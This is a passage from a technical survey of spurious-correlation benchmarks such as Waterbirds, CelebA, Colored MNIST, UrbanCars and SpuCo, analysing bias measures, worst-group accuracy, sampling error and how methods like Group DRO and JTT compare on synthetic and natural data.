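The counts for the two datasets fit this proposition well. In Waterbirds, 23% of the birds are waterbirds and 26% of the backgrounds are water, and φ is 0.81 for water and 0.93 for land. In CelebA, 15% of people are blond but 58% are women, and φ is 0.86 for "male" and only 0.11 for "female". Pasting 95% of each type of bird onto its own background makes the shares nearly match, while nothing in a collection of celebrity portraits makes the number of women match the number of blond people.

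The second proposition goes back to KL divergence and concerns shares that match but are far from even. As the rare label and its attribute value become rarer, with φ fixed, the magnitude of the rare value rises towards −log(1 − φ) and that of the common value falls towards 0. For φ = 0.8, the formula gives:

| Share of the rare label and attribute value | Magnitude, rare value | Magnitude, common value | Prevalence at 0.1 |
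|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.24 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 1.55 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A common attribute value gives a model little information about the label when almost every example has the common label anyway. For example, most COCO images don't contain a skateboard, so the absence of one is not very informative.

Kuang and colleagues' conclusion that high-prevalence benchmarks assume uniform shares is too strong. Only about a quarter of Waterbirds images show waterbirds or water backgrounds, yet its prevalence at 0.1 is 1. The proposition describes what happens as the shares become more skewed, and how much skew is too much depends on the threshold and φ.

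The empirical claim rests on very few cases. Each prevalence figure describes one attribute and one label from one dataset. COMPAS is tabular, with neither images nor text, which Kuang and colleagues acknowledge, but they argue that the dataset still reflects how bias is distributed in reality. Its risk levels are also the output of an algorithm, so the correlation describes how that algorithm scored people.

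In the benchmark pattern, each attribute value occurs mostly with its own label. Kuang and colleagues also plotted race and income in Adult, a census dataset, and age and creditworthiness in German, a credit dataset, and neither pair followed this pattern. CelebA followed it when they used heavy make-up as the label instead of blond hair, with gender as the spurious attribute. Whether CelebA's portraits support or contradict the claim that natural correlations have low prevalence therefore depends on which two annotations a researcher picks.

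CivilComments gives some support to the claim. Using Borkan and colleagues' toxicity rates, mentions of homosexual people have a bias magnitude of 0.13, since 28.4% of those comments are toxic, compared with 8.0% overall. Mentions of women have a magnitude of only 0.02. Of the five identities in the toxicity-rate table above, only homosexual people exceed the 0.1 threshold.

Kuang and colleagues could arguably go further, because COCO and COMPAS attracted attention for their biases, and an arbitrary attribute in an arbitrary dataset may well have even lower prevalence. But measuring prevalence one attribute at a time can also understate the problem. A picture without a skateboard may contain a tie, a surfboard or a handbag, each of which might correlate with gender, so the share of images with at least one misleading cue could be far above 8%.

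The choice of threshold causes trouble here too. To test methods on more realistic data, Kuang and colleagues designed three distributions for ten labels and ten attribute values, and applied them to a version of Colored MNIST with ten digits and ten colours:

- High magnitude and high prevalence: each colour goes with its own digit 98% of the time.
- High magnitude and low prevalence: only one colour does.
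- Low magnitude and low prevalence: each colour goes with its own digit 50% of the time.

If the digits and colours are all equally common, a 98% match gives a colour a magnitude of 3.20 and a 50% match gives it 0.37. In the version with one informative colour, the other nine still have a magnitude of 0.29 because, for instance, if nearly every 6 is red, any other colour almost rules out a 6. All these magnitudes exceed 0.1, the threshold used for the COCO and COMPAS figures, so all three versions have a prevalence of 1 at that threshold. The versions' names are accurate only at thresholds between 0.37 and 3.20. Even the low-magnitude version has a higher magnitude than "male" in CelebA.

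There is good evidence that Waterbirds-style correlations are an extreme case, and that matching shares depend partly on how people build benchmarks. The evidence is much weaker on how strong a typical natural correlation is. Measuring that would take a survey of many label and attribute pairs, chosen regardless of whether they were already known to mislead models.

### K, a measure that depends on the model

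The measures described so far can be calculated without training a model, which is also their main limitation. Bell and colleagues argue that how a spurious correlation affects a task depends on how often the label and attribute occur together, how easily a model can learn the attribute, and how difficult the intended label is to learn. Mutual information measures only the first of these factors.

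They illustrate this with a version of Waterbirds whose backgrounds are pure noise. The attribute labels are still "land" or "water", so mutual information is unchanged, but a network can't use the background to classify the bird. If the noise covers the bird instead, mutual information is again unchanged, but the network is more likely to rely on the background. Similarly, a network trained on Colored MNIST with greyscale inputs can't use the colours, however strongly they correlate with the digits.

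K measures the result of all three factors together:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y^{WG}_{test} \mid X^{WG}_{test},\, M_{RW})}{P(Y^{WG}_{test} \mid X^{WG}_{test},\, M_{ERM})}$$

*X* and *Y* with the superscript *WG* are the inputs and labels of the worst group in the test set. To calculate K, Bell and colleagues train the same network twice, once with ordinary ERM (*M_ERM*) and once with group reweighting (*M_RW*), which penalizes reliance on the spurious attribute. They compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the correct labels in the worst group.

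A high K means the reweighted model explains this group much better than the ERM model, so the correlation was making the task harder. A value near 0 means reweighting makes little difference, and a negative value means the reweighted model explains the group worse. Bell and colleagues call K a Bayes factor, but it compares two trained models, whereas a Bayes factor normally averages over all the parameters each model could have had.

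As written, the formula multiplies probabilities over every example in the group, so K would grow with group size. The reported values are so small that they are probably averages per example. If so, and if the logarithm is natural, the reweighted model gives the correct label about 3.7 times as much probability as the ERM model does on Waterbirds, where K is 1.32. On CelebA, where K is 2.39, it gives about 11 times as much.

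This reverses the order that mutual information and prevalence gave. Sagawa and colleagues' results are consistent with K. With group resampling, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA. The CelebA correlation looks weaker in the counts, but it hurt ERM more, and removing it from the training data helped more.

Bell and colleagues generally explain such differences by learnability, or how easily a network learns each feature. This is plausible here because faces fill most of a CelebA portrait and gender correlates with many visible cues, while the line between blond and light brown hair is often unclear. But they don't report how easily their network learns gender and hair colour separately. They ran this kind of test only for Animals vs. Plants.

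Judging by the counts, another part of the answer may be that K reflects only the worst group, while mutual information averages over the whole dataset. For blond men, the training data are almost as misleading as they are for waterbirds on land. A man in CelebA is 48 times as likely to be non-blond as blond, and an image with a land background in Waterbirds is 62 times as likely to show a landbird as a waterbird. CelebA scores low on mutual information mainly because being female is such a weak predictor of hair color, which doesn't help a model classify blond men.

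These odds also show that K can reflect label imbalance as well as the spurious correlation. In CelebA, non-blond people outnumber blond people by 5.7 to 1, and those odds are 8.4 times higher among men. In Waterbirds, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1, and those odds are 18.9 times higher on land backgrounds. Rare labels therefore account for more of the difficulty in CelebA than in Waterbirds. Reweighting by group corrects for both rare labels and the correlation.

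Results from Yang and colleagues allow a rough check of what K measures. In their setting with no group labels, reweighting balances only the classes. If K measures only the spurious correlation, this should not help much on benchmarks with a high K. The table below lists their worst-group accuracies and K for the image benchmarks that both papers cover. CheXpert is a set of chest X-rays with patients' race and gender as attributes, and ImageNetBG is a set of object photographs.

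| Benchmark | K | ERM | Reweighted by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 76.8% | 76.8% |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 82.1% | 83.1% |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 69.1% | 71.9% |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 41.7% | 73.7% |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 57.6% | 69.6% |

Class reweighting barely helps on Waterbirds, so its K probably comes from the backgrounds. On CheXpert, reweighting raises worst-group accuracy by 32 points, to nearly the 75.1% reached by the best method in Bell and colleagues' experiments, which used group labels. Yang and colleagues list only imbalanced labels and attributes as CheXpert's problems, not spurious correlation. CheXpert's K of 1.35 is close to that of Waterbirds, but the two values seem to reflect different problems. CelebA falls between the two. The comparison is only suggestive, because K is computed from probabilities rather than accuracies,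 and the two papers trained and selected their models differently.

ImageNetBG has no attribute labels in this collection of benchmarks, so K can compare ERM only with a model reweighted by class. Its score of −0.01 therefore doesn't measure whether the backgrounds mislead the network.

K doesn't separate synthetic benchmarks from natural ones either. Among the image datasets, CelebA and CheXpert, which have natural correlations, score highest. Waterbirds and Citybirds, both synthetic, are close behind CheXpert, and Colored MNIST scores 0.80. Animals vs. Plants, also synthetic, is near the bottom at 0.22. CivilComments has a K of 1.00, but that score comes from BERT, a language model, while the image scores come from ResNet-50. Bell and colleagues warn against comparing K across the two models.

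They checked how much K depends on their other choices. Replacing the reweighted model with one trained by Group DRO gave almost the same scores, with a correlation of 0.97 over all their datasets and modified versions. Changing the learning rate or the batch size of both models together gave scores that correlated above 0.9 with the originals. K also rose, as it should, when they strengthened the correlation within a dataset. It became less reliable when they randomly changed some of the attribute labels, so it depends on accurate annotations.

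Even when correlations over many datasets are high, the error on one of them can be large, and MultiNLI may be an example. Its K is −0.15, which suggests that negation words don't make the task harder. Yet Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 66.4% to 77.7% with Group DRO, while balancing the groups lowered it to 64.8%. A low K can mean that the correlation is harmless or that reweighting failed to remove it.

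## What control over the correlation buys

The argument for synthetic benchmarks has three premises and a conclusion:

- The builder knows the attribute of every example without error.
- The builder can vary the strength of the correlation and keep everything else fixed.
- Researchers can calculate the best attainable score.
- If a method's score changes, the correlation must therefore be the cause.

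Colored MNIST comes close to meeting all three premises, but Waterbirds meets only some of them.

### Attributes without annotation errors

A script sets the colour in Colored MNIST and the background in Waterbirds, and can record the value for each image. In CelebA and CivilComments, the attribute depends on what an annotator saw in a face or read in a comment.

Annotation errors affect small groups the most. Suppose CelebA's training set really had 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men, and annotators mislabeled the gender of 1% of each group. About 229 women would be labeled as men and make up 14% of the group labeled as blond men, while the 14 men labeled as women would hardly affect the much larger group of blond women.

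When Bell and colleagues randomly flipped background annotations in Waterbirds, such errors also weakened their difficulty score, K. The images stayed the same, so the backgrounds were as misleading as before. Bell and colleagues consider completely random annotations equivalent to having none.

The premise therefore holds for synthetic benchmarks and matters in practice. However, the script records each photograph's category, not what is visible in it, so one filed under "natural lake" may show mostly wooded shore.

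### The best attainable score

The best score on Colored MNIST follows from its two flip rates. A classifier that recognises every digit perfectly is limited to 75% accuracy, because labels are flipped at random and the digit's shape doesn't show which ones. A classifier that uses only colour is right with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the colour flip rate, so it scores 80% and 90% in training and 10% in testing.

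In both training environments, using shape as well as colour gives no higher accuracy than using colour alone, because colour is right more often when the two disagree. At *p* = 0.1, they indicate different labels in 30% of images (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9), and colour is right in three quarters of these. At *p* = 0.2, they disagree in 35% of images, and colour is right in 57% of these. Shape would only improve a network's confidence estimates.

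*Invariant Risk Minimization* accordingly lists a hypothetical optimal model with 75% accuracy in both training and testing, and *Fishr* (2021), which proposes another method for learning features that work across environments, gives the same target. But 75% is the best score only for a classifier that ignores colour. One that predicted the opposite of what the colour suggests would get 90% in the test environment, although nothing in the training data justifies this.

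Knowing this ceiling lets us split a method's shortfall into parts. The greyscale network's 73.0% is 2 points below the ceiling, as expected if it assigned 96% of digits to the correct half (0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.73). IRM's 66.9% is a further 6.1 points lower, most likely because it still partly uses colour.

Knowing the optimum also helped researchers find a fault in IRM. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* compared IRMv1, the practical version of the method, with the best invariant predictor. IRMv1 failed on the two-bit version of the problem, and the failure largely reappeared when the researchers trained networks on the coloured images. The theory also predicted that IRMv1 would do worse than ERM, but in these networks it did not.

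This ceiling exists because Arjovsky and colleagues randomized the labels, a separate decision from setting the strength of the colour correlation. Nobody did the same for Waterbirds, so its best attainable worst-group accuracy is unknown, as it is for CelebA. When Group DRO reaches 91.4% on Waterbirds, the remaining 8.6 points could come from the backgrounds, from birds that are hard to recognise or from wrong labels.

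A known optimum may also be computationally infeasible to reach. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, constructed problems in which exhaustive search can find the invariant feature from a reasonable number of examples, but no efficient algorithm can, provided that a related search problem is as hard as they assume. The result concerns worst cases and doesn't show that Colored MNIST is one. But it means that a method can fall short of a known optimum even when no better practical method exists.

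Zhou and colleagues also found that the differences between environments matter more than the number of environments. In one of their settings, the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so halving the difference quadruples that number. The two training environments of Colored MNIST have colour flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2. The gap between such rates, which the benchmark's builder chooses, affects how hard it is to discover that colour is unreliable.

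### Varying the strength

Bell and colleagues made altered versions of Waterbirds and CelebA to check that K responds as it should:

| Change | How they made it | Effect on K |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger correlation in Waterbirds | Changed a setting in the script that builds the dataset | Rose |
| Stronger correlation in CelebA | Left out some images, with the total held constant | Rose |
| Less visible backgrounds in Waterbirds | Added random noise to the background | Fell, except when background and bird were uncorrelated |
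| No background scene in Waterbirds | Used plain grey | Fell as far as with full noise |
| Less visible birds in Waterbirds | Added random noise to the bird | Rose |

The uncorrelated version is a control. If background noise had lowered K there too, the noise itself, rather than the loss of a misleading cue, would have been affecting the score. The grey background serves a similar purpose, because networks can memorize random noise.

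These experiments are good evidence that a builder can change a cue's frequency and visibility separately. Adding noise to the bird is less precise. It makes the intended task harder, and Bell and colleagues note that its outline remains visible even under heavy noise, so the network can still use the bird's shape.

Changing the frequency also changes the size of the minority groups, which is a subtler problem. Waterbirds has 1,113 waterbirds in its training set. About 556 of them would be on land if the backgrounds were split evenly, compared with 111 at a correlation of 90%, 56 at 95% and 11 at 99%. A drop in worst-group accuracy could therefore come from the stronger correlation or from having fewer examples. A builder could keep the minority groups the same size by adding majority images, but the dataset would then grow, so the strength can't change while both the minority groups and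 the total stay the same size.

Results from the Group DRO paper suggest that group size matters a good deal in Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues found that even a strongly regularized Group DRO model was 15.4 points less accurate on test images than on training images in the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. They added a term *C*/√*n_g* to each group's loss, which makes the model fit small groups more closely. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, whose smallest group has 56 images, but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA, whose smallest group has 1,387. Waterbirds is therefore probably difficult partly because of a shortage of examples, and a builder could create that shortage without any spurious correlation.

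### What a simulation added

The clearest benefit of control comes from a dataset without images. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied overparameterized models, which are large enough to fit every training example. They trained networks of different sizes on CelebA with group reweighting. The smallest network got 25.6% of the worst group wrong, while networks that fitted all the training images got more than 60% wrong, even though their average error was lower. For Waterbirds, they used a simpler model on a pretrained network's features. Its worst-group error was 26.6% at the best size and at least 42.4% once it fitted all the training data.

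The two image datasets could not show why this happened, because groups of real photographs can differ in more than the label and the attribute. For example, one group may have more wrong labels than another. The attribute may also be simpler to recognise than the label, or less noisy. A researcher can't adjust these properties one at a time.

Sagawa and colleagues simulated 3,000 training examples. Each has 100 core features that depend on the label and 100 spurious features that depend on the attribute. The label and attribute match in 90% of the examples. Random noise has a variance of 100 in the core features and 1 in the spurious features, so the attribute is much easier to infer from the features than the label.

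These settings determine the lowest error rate a classifier can reach using only the core features. Each core feature has a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the label. The average of 100 such features has a variance of 1, so it has the wrong sign 15.9% of the time. The simulation produced the same pattern as the images. The lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, from a fairly small model, and worst-group error levelled off at around 55% for very large models.

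They then changed one property at a time:

- When they replaced the spurious features with noise that carried no information about the attribute, large models no longer did worse on the worst group.
- When they made all the groups equally large, large models had a lower worst-group error than all the small ones.
- When they made the spurious features noisier, the harm from model size shrank and eventually turned into a benefit.

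Large models did worse on the worst group only if the majority groups were big enough and the spurious features were informative enough. Varying the noise level isolated this effect better than varying the share of majority examples, because it left the best possible worst-group error unchanged and had little effect on small models. Raising the majority share hurt models of every size, perhaps because it also changes the number of minority examples.

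Their explanation is that large models favour solutions that require memorizing as few examples as possible. A model that relies on the spurious features has to memorize the 300 minority examples, while by a rough count one that relies on the core features has to memorize about 480, or roughly 15.9% of all 3,000, because noise makes the core features misleading in those examples. With equal groups, 1,500 examples would break the correlation, so relying on the core features would require less memorization.

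Sagawa and colleagues also proved a version of this for a linear model under extreme conditions. With enough parameters, the model's worst-group error is at least two thirds, while a small reweighted model can stay below one quarter. The theorem requires at least 100 minority examples, and they can make up at most one in 2,001 of the total, so the dataset must have over 200,000 examples. The theorem shows that the mechanism is possible, but neither Waterbirds nor CelebA meets its conditions.

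The simulation does not show whether the same mechanism operates in photographs. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation assumes models prefer the spurious feature because it is less noisy. In real images, models might prefer it because the intended task requires a more complex function. Under strong regularization, larger models still did worse on the worst group in CelebA and in the simulation, but seemed to do better in Waterbirds. The datasets may not explain this difference, since the CelebA and Waterbirds experiments used different kinds of model.

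*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) extends the analysis from the reweighted models of the 2020 study to models trained with ordinary ERM, and works out how much they rely on a spurious feature. It proves a trade-off between this reliance and test loss, so using the spurious feature can improve performance on data like the training data. This agrees with the large models' lower average error, but it doesn't test the memorization account on images.

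### Cut-outs and wrong labels

Pasting birds onto backgrounds can introduce cues that neither the label nor the attribute describes. If a mask is slightly too large, a gull photographed at sea keeps a thin rim of water when pasted onto a forest. The rim would identify waterbirds in every group, so a network could score well on waterbirds on land without learning much about birds.

The version with grey backgrounds addresses part of this worry. Its birds are still cut-outs, yet K fell, so much of the difficulty must come from the scenes rather than the cutting and pasting. But K compares two models on the same images, so it wouldn't change if a rim of water helped both equally. The experiment therefore can't rule out cues of that kind.

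Waterbirds also has some wrong labels. Labels are assigned by species, so one mislabeled species makes the labels on all its photographs wrong. In the test set, wrong labels lower the best attainable score. If 3% of the birds labeled as waterbirds on land were really landbirds, a perfect classifier would score 97% on that group. Wrong labels can do more damage in training, because group reweighting gives a mislabeled landbird in this group the same 62-fold weight as a real waterbird on land.

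Knowing the background without error therefore doesn't guarantee that the groups are correct, because a group depends on the label too.

### Sampling error

Every accuracy on a test set is also an estimate, and its precision depends on the number of images. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* images right, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For worst-group accuracy, *n* is the size of the worst group, not the whole test set. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, and the Waterbirds test set has 642 waterbirds on each background. Results in the Group DRO paper support both counts. Its worst-group accuracies on CelebA correspond to whole numbers of images out of 180, such as 160 for 88.9% and 150 for 83.3%. For Waterbirds, the published standard deviations imply a group of about 608 to 675 images, and 565 correct out of 642 gives the reported 88.0%.

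| Test group | Images | Standard error at 88% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Blond men in CelebA | 180 | 2.4 points |
| Waterbirds on land in Waterbirds | 642 | 1.3 points |
| Waterbirds on land, if the test set were as skewed as the training set | 64 | 4.1 points |

Sagawa and colleagues split the test birds evenly between land and water backgrounds. Without that step, Waterbirds would give a less precise score than CelebA, as the last row shows. Colored MNIST gives a more precise score than either. The version in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) has 10,000 test images, so the standard error is 0.4 points at 75% accuracy.

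These errors are large enough to affect rankings. Group DRO beat group resampling by 5.6 points on CelebA (88.9% against 83.3%) and by 3.4 points on Waterbirds (91.4% against 88.0%). Treating the two scores on each dataset as independent gives a standard error for the difference of 3.6 points on CelebA and 1.7 on Waterbirds. The lead on Waterbirds is smaller but better established, at 2.0 standard errors compared with 1.5 on CelebA.

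The scores aren't independent, because both methods are tested on the same images. If the methods tend to fail on the same ones, the true error of the difference is smaller than the formula gives. But the formula also ignores variation between training runs, which could be considerable when a method has only 56 training examples of a group.

### Setting the strength in natural data

Subsampling sets the strength of a correlation without artificial images. In the overparameterization study, Sagawa and colleagues cut all four CelebA groups to the size of the smallest. A large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the images got 15.1% of the worst group wrong, compared with 25.6% for the small reweighted network trained on everything. Average error was about the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

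The memorization account predicts that result, so a claim that came from simulated data passed a test on natural photographs. The test isn't conclusive, because the same step also made blond and non-blond people equally common.

How much data subsampling costs depends on what else the builder wants to keep fixed. Each of the altered versions below has no correlation between hair colour and gender:

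| Version of CelebA | Blond men | Blond women | Other men | Other women | Images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,387 | 22,880 | 66,874 | 71,629 | 100% |
| Drop blond women only | 1,387 | 1,486 | 66,874 | 71,629 | 87% |
| Keep the original shares of men and of blond people | 1,387 | 1,920 | 7,916 | 10,961 | 14% |
| Make all four groups equal | 1,387 | 1,387 | 1,387 | 1,387 | 3% |

Dropping only blond women keeps most of the images, but it reduces blond people from 15% of the training set to 2%, so a method's score might change because the label has become rarer. Keeping the original shares gives a cleaner comparison but discards 86% of the images. To separate the effect of the correlation from that of the amount of data, a builder would also have to cut the correlated version to the same size.

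Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, likewise set the correlations in both synthetic and real-world datasets. They made the correlations extremely strong and kept them in the validation data, to imitate fields such as medicine where data are scarce. This left so few minority examples in the validation data that model selection became unreliable. The even validation split in Waterbirds avoids this problem.

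Subsampling CelebA can make its correlation weaker or stronger, so control over frequency doesn't require artificial inputs. Rendering also lets the builder control how visible the attribute is and record it reliably. The builder can make as many examples of a rare combination as they want, whereas subsampling CelebA still leaves only 180 blond men to test on.

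## What synthetic benchmarks leave out, and attempts to put it back

A synthetic benchmark can give precise, explainable results that hold only for that benchmark. The argument for this assumes that a result carries over to new data only if the benchmark and the new data share the properties that decide which method works, and that synthetic benchmarks fix those properties at unusual values. Waterbirds, for example, has one annotated misleading attribute, which networks learn quickly, and only two labels and four groups. If both assumptions are true, a method that does well on Waterbirds need not do well on data with more labels, several misleading attributes, or misleading attributes that networks learn more slowly.

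The first premise is hard to dispute in general, because without shared features a result could transfer only by luck. Researchers don't yet know which features matter. To find out, they have built datasets that add something Waterbirds lacks and compared methods on them. Such a dataset can show that a feature changes which methods work, but showing that Waterbirds is unusual in that feature would take measurements of many real datasets. The best such evidence is the low bias prevalence that Kuang and colleagues found in COCO and COMPAS, and it covers very few cases.

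### Several shortcuts at once

A shortcut is a misleading attribute that a model uses in place of the intended features. Li, Evtimov and colleagues argue in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that real images contain many possible shortcuts, while most benchmarks test only one. They built UrbanCars to test two, the background and a second object. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each image shows a car on an urban or country background, with an urban or country object, such as a fireplug or a cow, to its right.

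In the training set, the background matches the car in 95% of images, and the object independently matches the car in 95%. Both match in 90.25% of images, exactly one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or about 20 of roughly 8,000 images. In the validation and test sets, neither the background nor the object is correlated with the car.

Li and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell, compared with accuracy on data like the training data, when one or both cues pointed to the wrong type of car:

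| Method | Attribute labels in training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO | Background only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| JTT, first model trained for one epoch | None | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, first model trained for two epochs | None | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
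| Last Layer Ensemble | None | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

ERM's accuracy falls far more when both cues mislead than the sum of its drops when each misleads alone, presumably because the other cue still predicts the right answer when only one misleads. A benchmark with only one cue can't measure this effect.

The Group DRO results explain the paper's title. With labels for both attributes, all three drops shrank. With background labels only, the network relied less on the background, but its drop from misleading objects more than doubled. With object labels only, it relied less on the object and more on the background. This is likely because correcting for the background doesn't change how often the object matches the car, so the object becomes the easiest useful cue left.

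Worst-group accuracy would not show this side effect, because it measures accuracy only on the cars for which both cues are misleading. Group DRO with background labels raised accuracy on those cars from about 28% to about 40%.

JTT uses no attribute labels but has a similar problem, because the shortcut it corrects depends on how long its first model trains. After one epoch, or one pass through the training data, an ERM model's predictions agreed with the background in 82.6% of validation images and with the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. JTT accordingly reduced reliance on the background with a one-epoch model and on the object with a two-epoch model, but each time it increased reliance on the other shortcut.

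Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image, such as images with swapped backgrounds, and weights these layers by the kind of alteration it detects. It needs no attribute labels, but someone has to know beforehand which shortcuts exist.

The same paper also looks at shortcuts that nobody injected. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, many training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters naming a carton factory or a contact person. None of the carton images in the validation set has one. Li and colleagues added a transparent watermark to every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W. The benchmark therefore uses an artificial attribute to test for a correlation that occurs naturally in the training data.

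ResNet-50, a standard image network, was 40 points more accurate on images of cartons when the watermark was present. This is good evidence that the network uses the watermark, which should otherwise make an image harder to recognise. CLIP, which learns from images and captions collected from the web, gained 12 to 16 points.

ResNet-50's accuracy over all classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but the average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points. The watermark therefore probably interfered with recognition in other ways besides the shortcut.

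Li and colleagues report that fixing one shortcut also amplifies others on ImageNet, in tests of reliance on watermarks, textures and backgrounds. Most of these effects are small. The watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points with ERM and 32 with JTT, a difference of one image, since the validation set has 50 images per class. The effect is clearer with EIIL, another method that infers groups from a first model. The watermark lowered its overall accuracy by 33.5 points, compared with 25.4 for ERM.

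The methods in these comparisons retrained only the last layer, which may have limited their effect. Even so, the evidence for amplification is much stronger in the dataset with injected cues than in the one with natural shortcuts.

### Attributes that networks learn slowly

JTT and Learning from Failure rely on a model learning the misleading attribute before it learns the exceptions. If the attribute takes longer to learn, that delay shrinks. Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, tested this effect with SpuCoMNIST, a variant of Colored MNIST that puts a coloured patch behind each digit. It has five classes of two consecutive digits each, and 99.5% of the images in each class have that class's colour. The documentation for their software package, SpuCo, lists the other adjustable settings, including the number and size of the classes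 and the share of wrong labels.

Two of the settings control how easily a network learns the colour. A larger patch makes it easier, while spreading the same number of coloured pixels over varying positions makes it harder. Neither setting changes how often the colour matches the class, so the mutual information between them stays the same. Joshi, Yang and colleagues call the size of the patch its "magnitude", which is unrelated to Kuang and colleagues' bias magnitude.

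| Coloured background | ERM | JTT | Group DRO | Group resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large patch | 0.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% | 76.8% |
| Medium patch | 66.0% | 65.0% | 90.4% | 92.9% |
| Small patch | 97.0% | 94.8% | 96.6% | 95.8% |
| Little variation in position | 44.6% | 82.7% | 84.3% | 86.3% |
| Medium variation | 44.3% | 75.1% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| High variation | 86.4% | 32.5% | 92.3% | 92.2% |

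With a large patch, JTT matched the two methods that use group labels. With high variation in position, its worst-group accuracy was 54 points below ERM's and varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 43.7 points. Joshi, Yang and colleagues explain that when the colour takes longer to learn, no single point in training separates the groups well, so the first model's errors include many majority images.

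This strongly supports the first premise, because whether JTT does better or worse than ERM depends on a feature that Waterbirds keeps fixed. But the evidence comes from tinted digits, a more artificial dataset than Waterbirds.

SpuCoMNIST can also add wrong labels, another common feature of collected data. Mislabeling only 0.1% of the training images reduced worst-group accuracy from 74.8% to 56.9% for Group DRO, from 76.4% to 64.4% for JTT and from 76.8% to 64.2% for group resampling. So few errors matter because almost every mislabeled image moves from a majority group to a minority group of another class. If 0.5% of images belong to minority groups and another 0.1% are mislabeled into them, about one in six images in those groups has a wrong label. With less extreme correlations, the same number of mistakes would do less damage.

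*Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, a later version of the same paper by Joshi, Xue and colleagues, repeats the comparison of fast and slow attributes with more realistic images. In its dataset, SpuCoSun, the label is a type of place, such as residential or recreational, and a text-to-image model adds a misleading object. In the fast version, each kind of object has one form, so sports equipment is always a golf ball. In the slow version, it can be a basketball, golf ball or tennis ball. The images are otherwise identical.

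JTT's worst-group accuracy was 63.5% in the fast version and 55.8% in the slow one, a far smaller drop than in SpuCoMNIST. Spare, a method that clusters a first model's outputs early in training, dropped from 66.3% to 62.2%, while EIIL rose from 64.4% to 65.9%. With about 250 test images per group, each score has a standard error of around three points, so the changes for Spare and EIIL could be sampling error.

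### Real photographs, more classes and more groups

SpuCoAnimals, which appears in both versions of the paper, uses unaltered ImageNet photographs of landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. Landbirds usually appear on land, waterbirds on water, small dogs indoors and big dogs outdoors. Each class has 10,000 training images with its usual background and 500 with the opposite one.

Joshi, Yang and colleagues present this as a dataset of real-world correlations, but they set the ratio by choosing which photographs to include, so the correlation is synthetic. They also gave up the record of each image's attribute that a rendering script provides. Instead, they used CLIP to match each photograph to descriptions such as "forest background", and any wrong match put a photograph in the wrong group.

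They trained networks on it from random starting values because they were concerned that a pretrained network may already recognise birds, which makes it hard to tell what a method has contributed. Waterbirds is too small for this kind of training. Without pretraining, no method exceeded 52% worst-group accuracy there, about the same as guessing.

On SpuCoAnimals, ERM reached 9.5%, JTT 11.8% and Group DRO 36.7%, while group resampling with data augmentation did best at 49.1%. Joshi, Yang and colleagues concluded that existing methods are not very effective on realistic data. But when Joshi, Xue and colleagues started from a pretrained CLIP network, ERM reached 39.0%, JTT 57.4%, Group DRO 67.1% and group resampling 69.9%. JTT's lead over ERM grew from 2 points to 18, so the lack of pretraining seems to have contributed a lot to its earlier failure.

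The later version also compares datasets with different numbers of classes and groups. The last column of this table averages the published results of eight methods, leaving out ERM:

| Dataset | Classes | Groups | Average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2 | 4 | 3.4 points |
| Waterbirds | 2 | 4 | 6.9 |
| UrbanCars | 2 | 8 | 12.7 |
| SpuCoAnimals | 4 | 8 | 13.0 |
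| SpuCoSun | 4 | 16 | 15.1 |

Joshi, Xue and colleagues conclude that existing methods struggle more as the number of groups grows. Part of this pattern is statistical, because the lowest of 16 measured accuracies tends to be lower than the lowest of four, even if a model is equally good on every group. A model with a true accuracy of 80% on each of SpuCoSun's groups would still show a gap of about 4.5 points.

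The datasets also differ in subject matter, correlation strength and the pretrained network used. Joshi, Xue and colleagues acknowledge this and say a controlled experiment is impossible, because changing the number of classes or groups also changes other properties of the data.

Their claim about the number of classes has less support. They report that with four classes, methods that improve worst-group accuracy tend to lose average accuracy, and they contrast SpuCoAnimals with UrbanCars, which has the same number of groups. But in their SpuCoAnimals results, this pattern depends entirely on JTT, which has the lowest worst-group accuracy and the highest average accuracy of the eight methods. Among the other seven, the two scores tend to rise together.

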